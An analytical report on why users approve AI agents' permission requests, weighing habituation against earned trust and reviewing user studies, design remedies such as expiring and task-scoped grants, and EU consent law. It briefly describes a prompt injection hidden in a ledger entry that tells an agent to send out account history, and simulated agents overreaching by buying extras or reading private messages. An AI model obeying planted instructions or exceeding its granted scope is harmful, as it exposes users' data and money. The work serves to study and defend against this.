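The most quoted figure on agent permissions is that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. It comes from one sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduces the automatic check as a remedy for approval fatigue. Anthropic doesn't explain which users, months or prompts it counted. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%, about the same as Kiro's. That would mean refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but without knowing how Anthropic counted either time, nobody can tell whether users became less careful or the agent's requests improved.

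An approval rate is weak evidence of how much attention users pay. Suppose 3 in every 100 prompts deserve a refusal. A user who reads every prompt and refuses those three has an approval rate of 97%, but so does a user who reads none, presses "No" on three at random, and lets almost all the bad requests through.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for larger jobs, compared with 3% of single permission requests. So the people who readily approve commands are not inattentive in general. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, since a user may reject it because she wants a different approach, even if she doesn't think it is dangerous.

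Anthropic paid for a study of whether 1,053 professional testers would notice a dangerous request. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

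Habituation predicts that decline, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people, and nobody measured a change within one person. Anthropic doesn't mention randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, they may have been careless from the start. The testers also had less reason to care than a programmer at work, because they were not protecting their own files. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure, since it was arguing for its new default. Even so, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so ordinary users would have to be several times more careful before the prompts offered much protection.

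Software practitioners vary in how closely they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on this topic. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver something, read nothing and only tested the result.

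These answers are more useful than the approval rates in that people were describing a change in themselves. But they are less reliable because Salerno and colleagues did not watch anyone answer a prompt, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The share who became less careful is therefore probably higher than the third who admitted it.

The same survey also contains evidence that some users learn from experience which tools to trust. In it, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since users may approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. A system that learns from past answers would otherwise treat those approvals as instructions.

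### Sensitive data and mistakes

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a study of data sharing in which the content of a request mattered a good deal, which suggests that users don't press "Allow" only by habit. However, participants were poor at judging what data a task needed. The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States, excluded two, and asked the rest to imagine that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant responded to 20 of the assistant's requests for data, on subjects from entertainment to finance. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it once, refuse it once or always refuse it. In five of the 20 cases, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

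At least once, 97.0% of participants shared data the assistant didn't need, and 91.1% withheld data that a task did need. Their caution depended on how private the data sounded. When a task required the data, they withheld a Social Security number about 46% of the time and a child's name about 65% of the time. But they shared the name of their workspace in about 89% of the cases where the assistant had no use for it. Judging requests by how private the data sounds may protect people well enough from single disclosures. It leaves them less prepared for permissions that become dangerous only in combination, since none of those needs to sound private.

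For some tasks, participants had also chosen the data they thought the assistant would need. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they had wrongly judged it necessary, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

Participants were more cautious when the assistant asked for data it didn't need. When it asked only for what it needed, 82.8% of them chose "always share" at least once, and 68.0% chose "never share" at least once. When it also asked for unneeded data, the figures were 74.4% and 78.8%. Participants saw fewer cases of this second kind, so they had fewer chances to pick either option. That may explain part of the fall in "always share", but it can't explain the rise in "never share". We would expect this reaction if people were learning how reliable the assistant was, but not if they were habituating to its requests.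 But participants may only have been refusing a bad request, without becoming warier of the next one. The researchers had also asked them about privacy at the start and warned them with each decision that the assistant might collect too much, which few products do.

Practitioners also say they distinguish between requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights, and 58.9% said they would never give it access to their email or other personal information.

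That last figure matters for the assistant with the five requests, because its second request is to read email. Most of these practitioners say they would refuse. The survey can't show which of them, if any, would agree after first granting access to a calendar, and those are the people this report is looking for. The question was also about tools that mostly write code, which need access to email less than an assistant that makes appointments does.

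People's approvals at work follow risk less closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without a close look. Developers were most careful with passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often let agents read them without a close look. The share was highest, at 36%, for reaching the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference well within chance.

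Two other results are harder to explain by learning, since people who know the risks should be more careful. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). People who worked on systems where a failure could hurt someone also approved this way more often for six of the seven kinds of action. Wu and colleagues considered that heavy users might hear more news about agents, but the link with incidents remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who know the risks may have shifted their attention from the prompts to watching the agent work, which would fit Anthropic's interruption figures, but the survey didn't test this.

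### Differences between people

Wu and colleagues also asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between the kinds of work for only 2.1%. A developer who lets an agent test her code unsupervised tends to give it similar freedom in other kinds of work.

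This is what one would expect if people set permissions by personal preference, but it doesn't show that the preference came before their experience with agents. Developers who have had good results with agents would also give them more freedom in every kind of work. The other 70% of the variation is unexplained. It includes error in the answers and differences in how each developer treats different kinds of work, which could easily reflect what she has learned about the agent's strengths. Kind of work is also a crude measure of risk, since testing a payment system and testing a game both count as testing.

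The data-sharing study also looked at taste, using a model to predict whether a participant would always share or never share a given piece of data. Given only background facts such as the participant's age, education and stated attitudes to privacy and AI, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Always guessing "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share. The model's accuracy rose to 77.7% with the participant's answers to between one and four other questions, and to 85.1% with their full history.

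A person's own answers predict her other answers much better than her profile does. People seem to bring a fairly settled attitude to a new request, at least within one sitting and when no real data is at stake. Part of the growth in auto-approve among Anthropic's users could come from people gradually changing their settings to match that attitude. Companies that plan to let software answer prompts for users could therefore predict almost nothing from a new user's profile.

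### Which explanations the evidence excludes

None of these studies rules out any of the five explanations as a contributor, but some of them can't explain everything.

Strictly speaking, the foot-in-the-door effect can't explain the growth in auto-approve in Anthropic's February figures, because the effect depends on a request and, as far as Anthropic describes it, users turned on full auto-approve without being asked. Approving many requests may still have led them to see themselves as people who trust the agent, but no experiment has tested that. The effect could occur with prompts that do ask for something, but nobody has measured what share of Claude Code's users would approve the fiftieth request if it were the first. That would take a control group that sees only that request, and there isn't one.

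A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful. Heavier users staying and people changing settings to taste can't explain that. Some of the practitioners' memories may be wrong, but it would be strange if all of them were. How much of the rise in auto-approve from 20% to 40% comes from each cause remains open. Anthropic could find out from its existing records by checking how often people who reached 750 sessions used auto-approve in their first 50. If they already used it 40% of the time, their behavior did not change.

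Habituation can't fully explain what users approve either, because people reject plans, hesitate over Social Security numbers and react when an assistant asks for too much. But most of that evidence comes from people whom researchers had prompted to think about permissions. In the one study where people didn't know their approvals were being studied, most missed a dangerous command.

The strongest evidence for learning comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is reasonable to step in less because the agent fails less. However, the staff knew the product unusually well, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic also found that the longest turns among all users grew steadily through several model releases, from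 under 25 minutes to over 45. If users had only been responding to better models, the length should have jumped with each release. Growing trust would explain the steady increase, but so would more ambitious tasks or product improvements, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Learning and habituation are especially hard to tell apart because the same events contribute to both. A tester who has answered 50 prompts has also seen the agent take dozens of actions without visible harm. She may have stopped reading because the prompts bored her, or because she concluded that this agent doesn't ask for dangerous things. In either case she spends less time on each prompt and misses the dangerous command. The difference would show after a visible mistake, when someone who had been relying on the agent's record should start reading again.

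### What fifty clean actions justify

Whether the trust is earned also depends on how much the record justifies. Suppose that the assistant has handled 50 calendar entries without a mistake. The user began with no idea how reliable it was, so she treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After *n* clean actions and no mistakes, the probability she should give to the next one being clean is

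*(n + 1) / (n + 2)*.

The estimated probability that the next action will be clean is 1/2 before the first action and 51/52, or about 98%, after 50 clean ones. The user has good reason to trust the assistant with the next calendar entry, but less reason to expect a perfect run. The probability that the next 50 actions will all be clean is 51/101, so there is about an even chance that at least one will go wrong.

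She can infer much less about payments from the record. If the assistant's reliability with payments is unrelated to its reliability with calendars, her estimate for a payment stays at 1/2. If the two reliabilities are the same, her estimate rises to 51/52. If she thinks these possibilities are equally likely, her estimate should be about 74%. She can't learn which is true from more calendar entries, because she would see the same clean calendar either way.

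Mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose checking an action takes 25 cents' worth of her time, a wrong calendar entry costs her $5, and a wrong payment costs $300. If checking would catch every mistake, it makes sense to stop once the chance of a mistake falls below 1 in 20 for calendar entries and 1 in 1,200 for payments. By the same formula, she would reach the first threshold after 18 clean calendar entries and the second after 1,198 clean payments, so 50 would be far too few even if every one of them had been a payment.

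The calculation changes if she stops reading the prompts carefully. Suppose she catches only 13.6% of wrong payments, the rate at which the paid testers caught dangerous commands, and notices the rest later on her bank statement. Checking then saves her about $41 per wrong payment instead of $300, and about 160 clean payments are enough to justify stopping. She loses little protection by turning off prompts she barely reads, so auto-approve can be a sensible choice for a tired user even if the assistant has done nothing more to earn her trust. Her decision to use it is therefore not evidence that the assistant has earned more trust.

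The assistant's record may also look better than it is. She should count any entry she corrected before approving it as a mistake. All 50 actions may also have involved ordinary messages from people she knows. Those would give her very little evidence of how the assistant would handle an email written to deceive it, because an attacker picks the cases where the assistant is weakest.

### An experiment with four groups

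None of these studies compares a series of requests with one request for the same access. An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, comes fairly close. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. It compared approving each action, leaving the review to an AI model, and writing rules in advance about which consequences were acceptable. People who could set rules chose "ask" for most of them, which postponed the decisions until the actions came up. These rules stopped fewer of the agent's excessive actions than either alternative, and most of the excessive actions that went ahead did so because a person approved them when asked.

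People thus approved actions during the day's work that they wouldn't approve in advance. A request may be harder to refuse when the user has to approve it to finish a task. But the action may also have looked more reasonable in context than it had in the abstract. The experiment also had no group that decided on all the access in a single request.

A better test would need to randomly assign participants to four groups. Everyone would use the assistant as an ordinary chatbot for four weeks, so that all four groups got to know it equally well. On day 28, everyone would get the target request, which is to let the assistant use a payment card. To make the decision real, the researchers could load each card with $50 and let participants keep whatever was left.

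| Group | Requests before day 28 | Request on day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only | None | Use the card |
| All-at-once | None | Read the calendar, read email, send email and use the card |
| Stepwise, no evidence | Read the calendar, read email and send email, a week apart. The assistant doesn't use the access yet. | Use the card |
| Stepwise, with evidence | The same three requests. The assistant uses each grant and reports what it did. | Use the card |

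Comparing the stepwise group that saw no evidence with the target-only group would measure the foot-in-the-door effect, since the stepwise users said yes to smaller requests but learned nothing from the results. Comparing the same stepwise group with the all-at-once group would show whether asking in steps gets more people to grant all four permissions. Comparing the two stepwise groups would show how much the assistant's performance adds to approval.

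As in the 1966 experiments, the researchers would have to count everyone they assigned to a group, including people who refused an early request or stopped using the assistant. Random assignment spreads differences in taste evenly across the groups, and counting everyone keeps heavier users from dominating the average, so neither taste nor heavier use could explain a difference between groups.

Habituation would still confound the comparison, because the stepwise groups answer more prompts than the others before day 28. To match them, the target-only and all-at-once groups could get the same number of notices that users can only dismiss. The notices must not ask for anything, because even a trivial question could act as a first request if users say yes to it.

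The group without evidence might make the foot-in-the-door effect look smaller than it is. In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, women who agreed to answer a survey but never received it were less likely to let the men into their homes than women who answered it. A user who grants access that the assistant never uses is in a similar position to the women who only agreed. Users in this group should therefore do at least some of the work themselves, for example by choosing which calendars to connect.

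To separate learning from habituation, the researchers could have the assistant make two harmless but obvious mistakes, such as putting a meeting on the wrong day, for half of the group that sees evidence. If this half grants access to the card less often than the other half, they have been paying attention to the assistant's record. If both halves grant it equally often, the assistant's good results probably weren't the reason they agreed. The researchers could also time every decision. After the decision about the card, they could add one request unrelated to the assistant's job, such as access to health records, to find out who was still reading the requests.

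At the end, each participant would see a list of every permission she had granted, with a plain description of what they allow together, and could revoke any of them. People who grant access to the card in steps and then revoke it on seeing the list had probably lost track of how much they had granted. People who keep it after a few weeks of good results, but would have revoked it after bad ones, are the strongest evidence of trust that the assistant earned. The list has to come last because seeing it earlier would change later decisions.

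Detecting a foot-in-the-door effect of 7 points would take about 700 people in each of the four groups, or 2,800 in all. Splitting the evidence group in two leaves 350 in each half, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points between those who saw mistakes and those who didn't. Testing whether the steps work differently for careful and hands-off users would take many more people. Instead of recruiting that many, the researchers could measure how careful users are on the first day, with a few questions about data sharing, and report the comparison as a first estimate.

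## Ways to keep the total in view and limit it

The list of grants that ends the proposed experiment could also be a regular feature of an assistant, to help users who have lost track of what they granted earlier. Other designs deal with access that remains after it is needed, access that carries over from one task to the next, and prompts that people have stopped reading. Some of these remedies make another problem worse. For example, asking users to renew a permission every week limits leftover access but adds to the prompts they are tired of.

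### A list of everything granted

Suppose that once a month the assistant with the five requests showed its user a list of everything it may do and asked whether she wanted to keep it all. She would then be deciding on the total, which she had never done. The list is meant to help her compare each new total with the old one. The earlier proof that requests in steps can't leave her worse off than granting nothing depends on that comparison. She also needs to be able to drop single items, or she can only keep everything or give it all up.

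Ellis and Freeman's results suggest that listing the permissions may not be enough, so the page should also state what they allow in combination. "Can read all your mail and write to anyone in your name" is more informative than separate entries for reading and sending.

Apple has a narrow version of this for location. According to How-To Geek's *Why Your iPhone Keeps Asking You About Background Location Use*, a reminder introduced in iOS 13 shows how many times an app has used the phone's location in the background over the past few days and asks whether to keep allowing it. This is better than a bare list because it reports what the app did with its access. An assistant's monthly page could do the same, for example by reporting that the assistant opened 1,200 messages to find nine invitations.

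The reminders may have had a large effect. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019) cites an executive at the data company Location Sciences, who said background location data had fallen 70% since the release of iOS 13. But the same release removed "always allow" from the first prompt, so the reminders may have caused only part of the fall. Some users also complained that the reminders came back every few days even though they kept choosing "always allow".

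Apple's reminder covers one permission for one app, but an assistant's list would have to cover every service the assistant connects to. The consent pages that agents use today show one service at a time. The assistant's maker is in the best position to compile the full list, but it also has the most to lose if users start deleting entries.

The maker would also have to decide what happens when a user ignores the page. If her grants continue, the list does nothing for people who don't read it. In the study by Felt and colleagues, about 17% of people looked at a permission list. If each user had an independent 17% chance of reading each monthly list, about 67% would have read at least one after six months (1 − 0.83⁶). If the same people read it every time, the share would still be 17%. The real share is probably closer to 17%, since most people who skip one list will skip the next. If the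 grants lapse instead, people who ignore the page are protected, but an assistant they rely on may stop working without warning.

### Grants that lapse

Expiry removes permissions that would otherwise remain after they are needed. The shortest kind is a one-time grant. Since Android 11, prompts for access to the location, microphone or camera have included the option "Only this time". As Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* explains, the app can then use the data while the app is on the screen and for a short period afterwards. The next time the user opens the app and a feature needs the data, the app has to ask again.

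Android also resets an app's sensitive permissions to "denied" if the user hasn't used it for a few months. A user who returns to the app has to grant them again. Visontay and Jiang (2021) explain in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* that people with dozens of apps find it hard to keep up with what they have granted. Google introduced the feature in Android 11 and began extending it to phones running Android 6 to 10 in December 2021.

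Automatically removing unused permissions could limit how many an assistant holds. Suppose it gains one new permission a month and uses each for two months. Without removal, it holds 12 permissions after a year and 24 after two years. If each permission is removed after three months without use, it never holds more than five.

Android's rule wouldn't have this effect, because it tracks whether someone uses the app, not whether the app uses each permission. An assistant that its user opened every morning would keep all 24 permissions. It might keep them even if she never opened it, because an app also counts as used when another app or the operating system uses one of its components, according to Android Developers' *App hibernation*. Developers whose apps work mainly in the background, for example by syncing data, can also ask the user to exempt them. An AI agent would fit that description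 well, so the exemption could become one more request in the series. A removal rule for agents would have to track when each permission was last used.

Expiry can also produce many prompts. In 2024, Apple planned for its Mac operating system to ask every week, and after every restart, whether each app with access to the screen could keep it. TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* (2024) lists Photoshop, Chrome, Slack and Zoom among the apps affected, and describes the repeated prompts as unnecessary. 9to5Mac reported that Apple settled on a monthly prompt after Mac users complained. Someone with ten such apps would have answered about 520 prompts a year under the original plan, even without restarts, and about 120 under the revised one.

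The University of Michigan's *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device* told its staff that apps built on Apple's older recording software couldn't get permission for more than a month at a time. This kind of expiry clears out leftover permissions, but people who answer 120 nearly identical prompts a year are likely to stop reading them.

Android's automatic removal avoids most of that burden. It withdraws the permission without asking and prompts the user again only if they return to a feature that needs it. A sensible rule for an agent would be to let unused permissions lapse without a prompt and ask for renewal only for the few that could enable serious harm.

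Renewal is also a weaker check than it seems, because it repeats a request the user has already accepted. In the experiment by Fleming and colleagues, people sold more of their personal information the second time they had the chance. Letting a grant lapse also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the assistant copied a year of mail in its first week, letting the permission expire in the second month protects only new messages.

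### Grants tied to one task

An agent can carry access from one task to the next long before any expiry date. Matt Silverlock of Cloudflare, a company that runs network and security services, proposes a way to prevent this. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, starts from the rule that permission for one action should never carry over to another. In outline, the model works like this:

1. Someone writes a template for a kind of task. For a nightly check of a company's accounts, it might allow the agent to read three tables and post to one channel.
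2. When a task starts, the system works out what the template, the rights of the person behind the task and the data owners' rules all permit. The result is the most the agent can do during that task.
3. The agent gets a digital credential for that access, which expires no later than the task ends.
4. If the agent asks for protected data, the system first closes the routes by which the data could leak, and only then hands it over. Those routes stay closed until the task is over.
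5. The system logs what the agent did and may suggest changes to the template. If a person approves them, they apply only to future tasks.

The fourth step deals with permissions that are dangerous in combination. In Silverlock's example, an attacker hides an instruction in a ledger entry, telling the agent to send the full account history to an outside company's support desk. The template allowed contact with that desk, but the system removed that permission when the agent received a confidential report earlier in the task, so the attempt fails. An assistant built this way could read its user's mail to find an invitation but could not write to strangers until it finished that job.

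The fifth step moves the decision to widen access away from the moment when a task needs it. Under the incremental procedure that many agents use, a user approves a larger scope while her task waits. In Silverlock's model, nobody can widen the access of a task that is already running, and the person who reviews the template can look at a record of many past tasks. Silverlock adds that repeated refusals are poor evidence for widening access, because an attacker can keep attempting a forbidden action until it looks routine.

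Silverlock proposes this design but reports no test of it. It seems to suit companies better than private users. A company can pay someone to write templates for its routine jobs, but a person who asks her assistant for a different task every day would have to approve a new template each time or rely on the vendor's. A broad template that she reuses daily would come close to a standing permission, although each task would still have a time limit and closed routes.

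Limiting each grant to a task limits how much access the agent accumulates, but it doesn't remove the foot-in-the-door effect on the person granting it. If she let the agent use her card for a train last week and a hotel yesterday, both grants may have expired, but she may still be more willing to say yes today.

Approvals for single actions are also weaker if the agent can operate the screen where the user gives them. Biometric Update recommends that confirming riskier requests require something an agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a physical key.

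### Approvals with a boundary

An approval can cover a limited range of similar actions, which is broader than approving one action and narrower than allowing a tool forever. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that offers approvals of this kind. It sits between an agent and the tools the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol.

When an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices, an ordinary prompt lets the user allow the search tool once or always, and "always" also covers a later search of her whole home folder. ConLeash lets her allow searches in that one folder. It describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does to it, such as reading or deleting. A new action runs without a prompt only if it stays within an approved boundary in all four respects. Otherwise,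 the user has to decide again. She can also write rules in ordinary language that no later approval can override, such as never sending files from outside the project to other people.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, nine of whom used AI agents daily. Beforehand, only 3 of the 16 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. In a session of about an hour, each person supervised recordings of an agent's work, three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and systems.

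| | ConLeash | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which people chose "Always Allow" | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| What "Always Allow" covered | Actions within a stated boundary | Every use of the tool |

ConLeash also let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it, and one had no preference.

Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, but with so few participants the plausible range is about 54% to 96%, even if they were a random sample of users, which they weren't. The direction of the main result is more certain, because 15 of the 16 chose "Always Allow" more often with ConLeash. The size of that effect could be quite different among other users, since these participants were recruited through a university department's mailing list and were on a video call with one of the system's designers.

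Most participants said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, but they chose it in only 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts. They may have been more careful than usual because a researcher was watching, or three tasks may have been too few to tire them. Either way, the study gives little evidence of what people would do with ConLeash after a month.

Choosing "Always Allow" more often isn't an improvement in itself, either. Li and colleagues argue that the limited grants made people safer because any action outside the boundary triggered a new prompt. Each limited grant is safer than an unlimited one, but participants using ordinary prompts mostly allowed actions one at a time, which leaves no standing permission. Whether those participants were safer depends on whether they read the prompts.

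In a separate test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, in which agents took 1,435 actions. They counted 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had approved earlier. Ordinary "Always Allow" settings would have caught none of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to count these actions, and they acknowledge that auto mode is meant to detect dangerous actions, not unapproved ones. Still, about one action in five fell outside the earlier approval, so an unlimited grant covers many actions that the user never considered. ConLeash would have prompted the developer about the 278 actions it caught, or five to six per session.

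ConLeash keeps each grant narrow, but it doesn't keep the total small. Li and colleagues intend the boundaries to start narrow and widen with each decision as trust grows, so a user could still end up granting broad access through steps she barely noticed. Its rules also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". It would work better with a list of everything granted and an expiry date. It also needs to be faster, because a language model takes about 4.7 seconds to classify each action before the fast check of the rules begins.

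### Rules that people write in advance

If people approve too much in the middle of a task, deciding beforehand what to allow might help. Yan (2026) tested this in the August 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, and analysed results from 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked for, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and announcing the trip in public.

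Only one of the three groups had anything to do before the day began. Its members wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Excessive actions stopped | Excessive actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
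| An AI model first, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After adjustments, the gap between the people who wrote rules and the people who approved every action was 20 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. The gap with the AI model's group was about 15 points, but was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts but saved little time once Yan included the time people spent writing the rules.

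Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, users had to decide on 199 excessive actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 went through under "allow" rules. None of that day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have interfered with any task, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

It is harder to explain why the people with rules approved more when the assistant asked them. They saw only actions they hadn't already forbidden, which may have bothered them less. But this can't fully explain the difference, because when we count every excessive action, including those that "never" rules blocked, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. Having written the rules, people may have assumed they had broadly accepted any action the assistant raised. That is a guess, and Yan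 says the experiment can't identify the reason.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Nineteen of the 35 people with rules joined after random assignment had ended, because Yan needed more of them. The gap with the first group was 25 points among people who joined earlier, so the late recruits didn't create it, but that estimate includes only 16 people with rules. Nobody's money or messages were at stake. The four categories were also broad, so a single spending rule couldn't allow an assistant to pay for the airport ride but not the lounge.

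Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions they would be asked to approve before they choose "ask". An assistant could also turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one colleague. This would settle more decisions in advance, but it would also turn a habit of approving into a standing permission, so the quality of the rule depends on the quality of the earlier approvals.

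People in all three groups felt equally in control. A company therefore can't use people's sense of control to show that its permission settings protect them.

### What European law requires

The designs so far are optional, but the law regulates some ways of asking for access. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under its explanatory text, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't consent separately to different uses of their data where that would be appropriate. The European Data Protection Board, a body of EU data protection regulators, says in its 2020 guidelines on consent that companies take away people's freedom to choose when they merge several purposes into one request.

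In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to Meta. It held that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need, without giving up the service altogether. An assistant that offered its five permissions only as a package might break this rule, particularly if some of them were unrelated to what the user wanted.

The GDPR therefore pushes companies towards separate requests, which a foot-in-the-door sequence also depends on. But companies can make these requests at the same time. A single page with five unticked boxes lets a user consent to each use separately while seeing the whole list.

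The Board's guidelines treat specific consent as a safeguard against *function creep*, the gradual widening of what a company does with data people have agreed to hand over. A company that relies on consent has to ask again before using the data for a new purpose. This makes it harder to widen the use unnoticed, but it also means more requests. The Board warns of "click fatigue", in which requests come so often that they no longer work as warnings. It also recommends renewing consent at appropriate intervals, though the GDPR sets no time limit. These rules don't require a company to ask for a decision on everything it has collected so far, so a user could give valid consent five times without ever considering the total.

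The GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. If the folder permissions in Claude Cowork relied on consent, the lack of any way to revoke them in the app would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But pressing "Allow" isn't always consent in the legal sense. A company can also process data when this is necessary for a service the person has ordered. That may well cover an assistant that reads a calendar because its user asked for help with appointments. The conditions for consent wouldn't apply then, but others would, such as the duty to collect no more data than necessary.

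Other European rules address companies that keep asking. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms need consent to combine people's data across their services. If someone refuses, the platform may ask again for the same purpose only once a year. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms and mentions repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. But the ban covers mainly services that publish their users' content and doesn't apply to practices covered by the GDPR, so a private assistant would often fall outside it.

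These two acts are aimed at companies that won't accept a refusal. In a foot-in-the-door sequence, the user agrees to each request and the company then asks for something different. The Board's 2023 guidelines on deceptive design in social media come closer to covering this. They describe "continuous prompting", in which a service wears people down with repeated requests for more data or for agreement to another use. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that use purposely manipulative techniques, but only where they distort people's decisions and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Requests for calendar access and then email access, each with an honest reason, would probably not break any of these rules.

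Phone operating systems have stricter limits on asking again. Since Android 11, if a user refuses a permission twice, Android stops showing that app's requests for it. An iPhone app can prompt the user to upgrade to constant location access only once, according to mackuba.eu's *What's New in Core Location*, a developer's notes on an Apple talk. An agent's maker could copy both rules, which would also limit door-in-the-face tactics, since these depend on asking again after a refusal.

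### When widening access in steps is prudent

Granting access in steps creates risks, but it can also be the most sensible approach. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an assistant is reliable. Full access is worth 10 to her if the assistant is reliable and −50 if it isn't. If she has to decide on everything at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so she should refuse.

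Now suppose she can let the agent read her calendar for a month first. If it is unreliable, she finds out, removes it and has lost only 1. Ignoring any gain from the trial itself, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. Four times out of five she ends up granting a total she would have refused on the first day, and both decisions are right because the trial has shown her that the agent is reliable.

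The gain depends on how many unreliable assistants the trial catches. If a share *b* of them get through the month without a visible mistake, she gives them full access and the expected value falls to 7.8 − 9.8*b*. At *b* = 0.5 it is 2.9. At *b* = 1, when the trial catches none of them, it is back to −2. Since a clean calendar record is weak evidence about other kinds of work, the trial may be close to useless for deciding on access to mail. The evidence should come from work similar to what the next permission allows, such as drafting messages before sending them, or making small payments with a limit before large ones.

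She also needs to be able to undo the grant easily. If her appointments exist only in the assistant by the end of the trial, and she would therefore lose 40 instead of 1 by leaving, the expected value falls from 7.8 to 0. The loss stays small if she can withdraw the grant in the app and still use her data elsewhere.

The last condition is that the loss of 50 includes what the permissions make possible together. If she considers each permission separately and puts the loss at 20, full access seems worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on the first day. She would then see no need for a trial and would dismiss poor results from one. For this condition, the plain description of combined access on the monthly page matters most.

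ConLeash and Silverlock's model both widen access on the basis of experience. ConLeash lets the user widen a boundary in the middle of a task, which is convenient, while Silverlock's model delays the change until the next task. Waiting seems wiser for permissions that could do serious damage, because a user rushing to catch a train isn't weighing evidence about the assistant. For permission to search one more folder, the inconvenience of waiting would outweigh the protection.

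One could object that showing people all the access they have granted won't help, because they will either ignore the list or be frightened by it. Studies described earlier offer some evidence for both, since few people looked at Android's installation list and most participants in the data-sharing study withheld data that a task needed. A page stating that an assistant can read every message and spend money would surely put off some people who would have welcomed its help.

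Some users will ignore a list of the permissions they have granted, and others will read it and take fright. Those who ignore it need limits that work without their attention, such as unused grants that lapse and ceilings that tasks can't exceed. Those who take fright lose less if they can revoke access to the card and keep the calendar, and if the page also shows what the access was for and how often the assistant used it. Some will still give up permissions that would have served them well. That is a real loss, but they can grant the permission again when they miss it, whereas a user who was wrong to keep it may not be able to recall the messages or money that the assistant has already sent.
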